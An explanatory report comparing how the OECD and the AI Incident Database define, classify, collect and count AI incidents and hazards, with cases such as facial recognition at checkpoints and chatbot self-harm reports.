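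Under the OECD's 2024 definition, the same events are a hazard if nobody was hurt. Running a red light breaks traffic law, but a breach of law makes an event an incident only if the law protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. The events might well be a serious hazard, because a collision at an intersection could plausibly kill someone.

The two schemes also differ on when the classification changes. If someone had discovered the fault in the mapping program before any car missed a light, the AIID would have filed the report as an issue, then created an incident once a car ran a light and endangered people. The OECD would have called both the fault and the dangerous drive through the intersection hazards. Its earlier draft put the two in separate categories, and the self-driving car in that draft's example of a near miss closely resembles Incident 8. The example may have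 come from the AIID, but a car missing a stop is such an obvious illustration that the resemblance is weak evidence of this.

### Facial recognition at checkpoints

Conversely, the OECD's definition can include an event that the AIID initially held back, as with Israeli facial recognition systems. In their November 2022 paper, McGregor and colleagues wrote that the database had received at least nine reports about such systems at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had not accepted them as incidents, "pending a known misidentification of a Palestinian". They recognised that the system's existence could itself be treated as affecting Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but doubted that this would pass the but-for test.

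Under category (c) of the OECD's definition, use of the system is an incident if it violates human rights, even if the software identifies everyone correctly. If it doesn't violate them, it could still be a hazard, because a wrong match could plausibly lead to a wrongful arrest. The classification therefore depends on who decides whether there has been a violation. Participants in the 2022 workshops had disagreed about whether to require legal precedent, and the 2024 paper does not settle the question. It lets each jurisdiction determine which incidents and hazards to address, which is little help when a state's own forces operate the system.

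The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automatically detects events in news reports, gives some idea of how the definition works when software applies it. Its methodology page, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, uses the 2024 definitions. The OECD's entry *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022) covers a facial recognition system that Israeli soldiers use in the West Bank. The monitor classifies it as an incident because the system's use "leads directly to violations of human rights and privacy". The page carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, so the label is evidence that the wording permits this classification, but not that governments have accepted it.

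The AIID came to a similar result. Its *Incident 368* covers Blue Wolf, names Palestinians living in the West Bank as the harmed party, and describes the harm as surveillance, without mentioning a misidentification. Its ten reports include a 2019 article about facial recognition at checkpoints, and its editor was Khoa Lam, a co-author of the 2022 paper. These are probably some of the reports that the editors had held back. The record does not show when Lam created it, but judging by its number, it was probably in late 2022, since a chart in McGregor and colleagues' blog post that December shows slightly more than 400 incidents. If so, the editors accepted the rights-based view within weeks of publishing their doubts about it. The OECD's concept note, which refers to human rights, dates from the same month as the paper, but no source connects the two.

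The AI Incident Database's *Incident 659* describes a later case in Gaza, in which a military programme using different software allegedly misidentified people. It cites the detention of the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha in November 2023. The OECD monitor's entry on the programme, *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* (2024), also classifies it as an incident, citing false matches and the wrongful detention of civilians. A case like this meets even the stricter test that the AIID's editors had set in 2022.

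## The reporting framework and the two incident collections, 2024 to 2026

The OECD's expert group worked on the definitions, which determine which events to report, at the same time as a reporting framework, which sets out what a report should contain. The group reviewed drafts of the framework at four meetings between February and October 2024, and the OECD published the definitions between the second and third meetings. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, approved the final framework that December, and the OECD published it in early 2025.

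Perset and colleagues name the AIID as one of the framework's four sources, and the only one not run by the OECD. The definitions paper had not cited the AIID, so this is the OECD's most explicit use of the database.

### How 88 criteria became 29

Perset and colleagues began by collecting criteria, meaning the separate pieces of information that a record can hold, such as a date or a type of harm. Their sources were:

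- the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, which describes a system's context, data, model and tasks (37 criteria)
- the AIID, through the second edition of CSET's harm taxonomy (70 criteria) and the GMF taxonomy of causes (18)
- the OECD's portal on product recalls, which covers 47 jurisdictions (16)
- AIM, the OECD's own monitor of AI incidents in the news (27)

Perset and colleagues identified 88 candidate criteria and kept 29. Ten are "recurrent", meaning they appear in at least three of the four sources. They judged the other 19 "complementary" because these add essential details, such as who submitted the report or how many people were harmed. The OECD's blog post about the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, adds that feedback from policymakers and AI experts also affected the selection.

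Perset and colleagues state that the 88 candidate criteria came from all four sources, not just from the AIID, whose two taxonomies also have 88 criteria between them. The four sources' separate counts add up to 168, and Perset and colleagues do not explain how 168 became 88. Merging duplicates across the sources is probably not the whole explanation. A merged list would have at least the AIID's 88 criteria, and it would have exactly 88 only if the other three sources had added nothing. That is unlikely, since the classification framework has 20 criteria on data and models alone. The OECD probably also combined or dropped some of the AIID's criteria.

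The candidate criteria fall into eight groups, five of which come from the classification framework and contain 51 candidates. The other three groups contain 37 and cover the incident's basic details, the harm, and any further information. The classification framework has no such groups, so these 37 probably came from the AIID, the recalls portal and AIM. The OECD then kept nine of the 14 criteria on basic details, but only four of the 17 on harm, three of the 15 on AI models and one of the ten on data. CSET's harm taxonomy was by far the largest source, and the OECD seems to have dropped most of its detail.

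The four schemes used to test for recurrent criteria were not independent, although the test makes their agreement look independent. When the OECD launched a trial version of AIM in October 2023, it said that the monitor's filters mirrored the classification framework. A criterion in one was therefore likely to be in the other, and then needed only one more source to pass the test. The recalls portal was built for faulty consumer products, so the AIID was often the more likely third source.

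Perset and colleagues give affected stakeholders, sector and country as examples of recurrent criteria. The classification framework and AIM both record affected stakeholders, but the recalls portal does not appear to, so this criterion probably passed the test because of the AIID. Country may have passed for the same reason, since AIM and the portal record it but the classification framework apparently does not. These two criteria are the AIID's most traceable contributions to the reporting framework, although the OECD could have kept either as complementary even if it had failed the test.

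### The framework's fields and the AIID's

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. The table lists all seven, followed by some of the optional ones.

| OECD framework | Mandatory? | Nearest equivalent in the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Incident title, written by an editor |
| Description | Yes | Incident description, written by an editor |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | No basic field; editors apply a but-for test, and GMF covers technical causes |
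| Submitter's details | Yes | Submitter's name, or anonymous |
| Supporting material | Yes | Attached reports |
| Severity | Yes | No basic field; first CSET taxonomy only |
| Type of harm | Yes | No basic field; CSET taxonomies |
| Date of first known occurrence | No | Incident date |
| Country | No | No basic field; CSET taxonomy records locations |
| Developer or deployer | No | Alleged developer and alleged deployer, in separate fields |
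| Affected stakeholders | No | Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties |
| Name and version of the system | No | Implicated systems |
| Actions taken | No | Incident responses |

The AIID's basic record contains less information than its taxonomies suggest. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) listed its fields as a number, title, description, date, deployer, developer and harmed parties. They criticised the lack of fields for severity, cause and location. The taxonomies cover much of this, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to the full database. The OECD therefore took its AIID criteria from annotations that most incidents lack.

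The OECD's mandatory fields also require more of the submitter than the AIID's. An AIID contributor can submit a news article and leave the classification to an editor. Under the OECD framework, the submitter must choose how the AI system relates to the incident: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, failure to comply with the law, or another answer. Submitters can select several options and explain them in their own words, but there is no standard way to mark an answer as uncertain. The OECD used the AIID's taxonomies but did not adopt GMF's "known" and "potential" labels or the AIID editors' use of "alleged".

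The severity field turns the OECD's 2024 definitions into a list of options: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". A near miss has no option of its own, so someone reporting Uber's red-light violations would have to choose one of the two hazard labels.

Submitters must also give details such as their role, email address and affiliation. The AIID accepts anonymous reports. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 934 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions were anonymous, and 123 named contributors supplied the rest. Contact details make reports easier to check, but requiring them may deter some of the whistleblowers whom participants in the OECD's 2022 workshops wanted to reach.

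### Automated detection and human editing

AIM applies the OECD's definitions with software. Since November 2024, according to the OECD's methodology page, it has worked as follows:

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring platform, groups articles about the same happening into "events". AIM retrieves those tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
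3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if the models first labelled it an incident.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, generates a title, a summary and details such as harm type and country from three articles.
5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them.

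The methodology page puts the resulting number of incidents and hazards at around ten a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. It doesn't mention a human editor at any step.

A person makes these decisions at the AIID. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to use AI tools for research, but require them to open the source and check every important field. They warn against trusting generated summaries or suggested entities. This care makes the AIID's coverage slower and less complete. Most contributors submit incidents when they happen to read about them, whereas AIM checks the news every day.

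The two collections differ most in how they handle later news. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to become separate events. AIM also generates the summary when it first adds the event, so the summary may not reflect later corrections. AIID editors attach lawsuits, recalls and regulators' findings to the original incident, however late they arrive. The AIID guide's example of an additional report is a regulator's investigation of a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, which AIM would probably list as a second incident. If later reporting undermines a central claim, for example by disputing that a video is a deepfake, AIID editors are supposed to revise the record or remove it from the incident collection.

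### Open submissions and collaboration

Perset and colleagues planned to let the public submit incidents to AIM, both to fill gaps in news coverage and to test the reporting framework in practice. They wrote that the AIID's "submission and vetting process can provide valuable lessons" for the new system. They also stated that the OECD and the AIID collaborate on monitoring and reporting, with a focus on "synergies and complementarities", but described no joint project.

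Open submissions had not begun by early December 2026, almost two years after the framework's approval. The OECD's methodology page still described the process as "currently being developed". It did not mention the AIID, any data exchange between the two collections, or shared identifiers like those McGregor and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The collaboration has no documented product, though the OECD and the AIID may well exchange advice in private.

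The OECD has made more progress with another part of its plan, tagging AIM's news entries with the framework's criteria. The methodology page lists title, summary, country, industry and affected stakeholders among the criteria now in use. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. The AIID already accepts such documents, and its editors prefer them to news articles when the documents directly establish an event, so the two collections' sources may become more similar.

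### Issues, hazards and near harm in 2026

Paeth and colleagues had promised to harmonise the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but this had not been completed by October 2026. The AIID's submission form offers a choice between "Incident" and "Issue", and Atherton and McGregor tell contributors to use "Issue" for "a hazard or concern without a qualifying event". They set out the AIID's definitions, which still count near harm as an incident, without referring to the OECD's.

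To harmonise the two schemes, the AIID would have to rename its issues as hazards and also reclassify its near-harm incidents, because the OECD counts near misses as hazards. It cannot reclassify them automatically, because its basic record puts "harmed or nearly harmed" parties in a single field. CSET's second taxonomy separates harm events from near misses and issues, but by 2024 annotators had applied it to only a minority of incidents. For the rest, someone would have to reread the reports. Atherton and McGregor are wary of broad changes to old records, and ask that any such project have a defined scope and a record of what changed.

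Some of the AIID's issues might be incidents rather than hazards under the OECD's definitions. The AIID files a study of biased decisions as an issue if it shows only an overall pattern and no identifiable events. The OECD counts a "series of events" that violates human rights as an incident, so the same study could be evidence of one. Some of the AIID's incidents are also hazards under the OECD's definition.

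### What this does to the counts

*A pragmatic classification framework*, which McGregor co-wrote, compared the two collections in 2026. The AIID had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM has more than six times as many incidents, probably mainly because of the way AIM gathers and groups news. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collections with different definitions may capture different types of events, but the definitions cannot explain most of this gap. The AIID, unlike AIM, counts near harm as an incident, which should make the AIID's total larger.

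A test case in the same paper supports this. The researchers looked for cases in the United States where a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to search both collections and then inspected the matches:

| | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

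AIM had over six times as many matches as the AIID for 2025, but half as many distinct cases. Most of its 77 entries were duplicates or "composite narratives", meaning articles about a general pattern rather than a single event, so the number of entries greatly overstates the number of cases. Many entries were about lawsuits, which are usually filed much more than four days after a death. The numbers are small, and the researchers may have missed cases because they had to filter AIM's results by the OECD's labels and download them in batches of up to 100.

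The AIID's entries were not all individual cases either. Three of the 12 reported safety tests, and three were composite narratives, including one about OpenAI's figures on users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The researchers estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them in two of the composite narratives.

Even an accurate count would not show whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous, because far more people were using them. The researchers estimated that relevant conversations in the United States rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They based this on OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent, and on data about user numbers and web traffic. Conversations with a harmful response rose more slowly, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the risk per conversation fell.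 The researchers had medium confidence in these rough estimates, which assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

Neither the AIID nor the OECD has fully settled where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. The AIID records the scandal as a single incident, although each family's case could have been recorded separately. For disinformation campaigns, Atherton and McGregor let editors create one incident for the campaign and another for an individual event within it, if both are useful to researchers. This makes events easier to find, but the same harm can be counted twice.

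### Use by governments

Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the framework, but few have a reporting scheme to test it in. According to *A pragmatic classification framework*, only the EU and California had laws requiring AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, and New York was to follow in 2027. The California and New York laws apply only to a few frontier developers and to very serious events.

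Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD framework with the European Commission's draft templates for reports under the AI Act and find different priorities. The Commission asks for the exact product, by serial number and software version, and for a likely cause first and a definitive one in a later report. The OECD asks for more information about how a system was deployed and who was affected, and for detailed causes from the start. The 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting that Frase co-wrote has its own list of required information. Sidhu and colleagues do not name any government that uses the OECD framework.

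Agarwal and Nene's schema is another separate effort, although Agarwal works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre of India's communications ministry and India took part in the OECD's discussions. They built it from the fields of the AIID and of AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Their paper predates the OECD's published framework, so they were not rejecting it. They cited the OECD's definition and suggested that a lawsuit over copyrighted training data might not fit it. Perset and Aranda, however, had given copyright infringement during training as an example of an incident.
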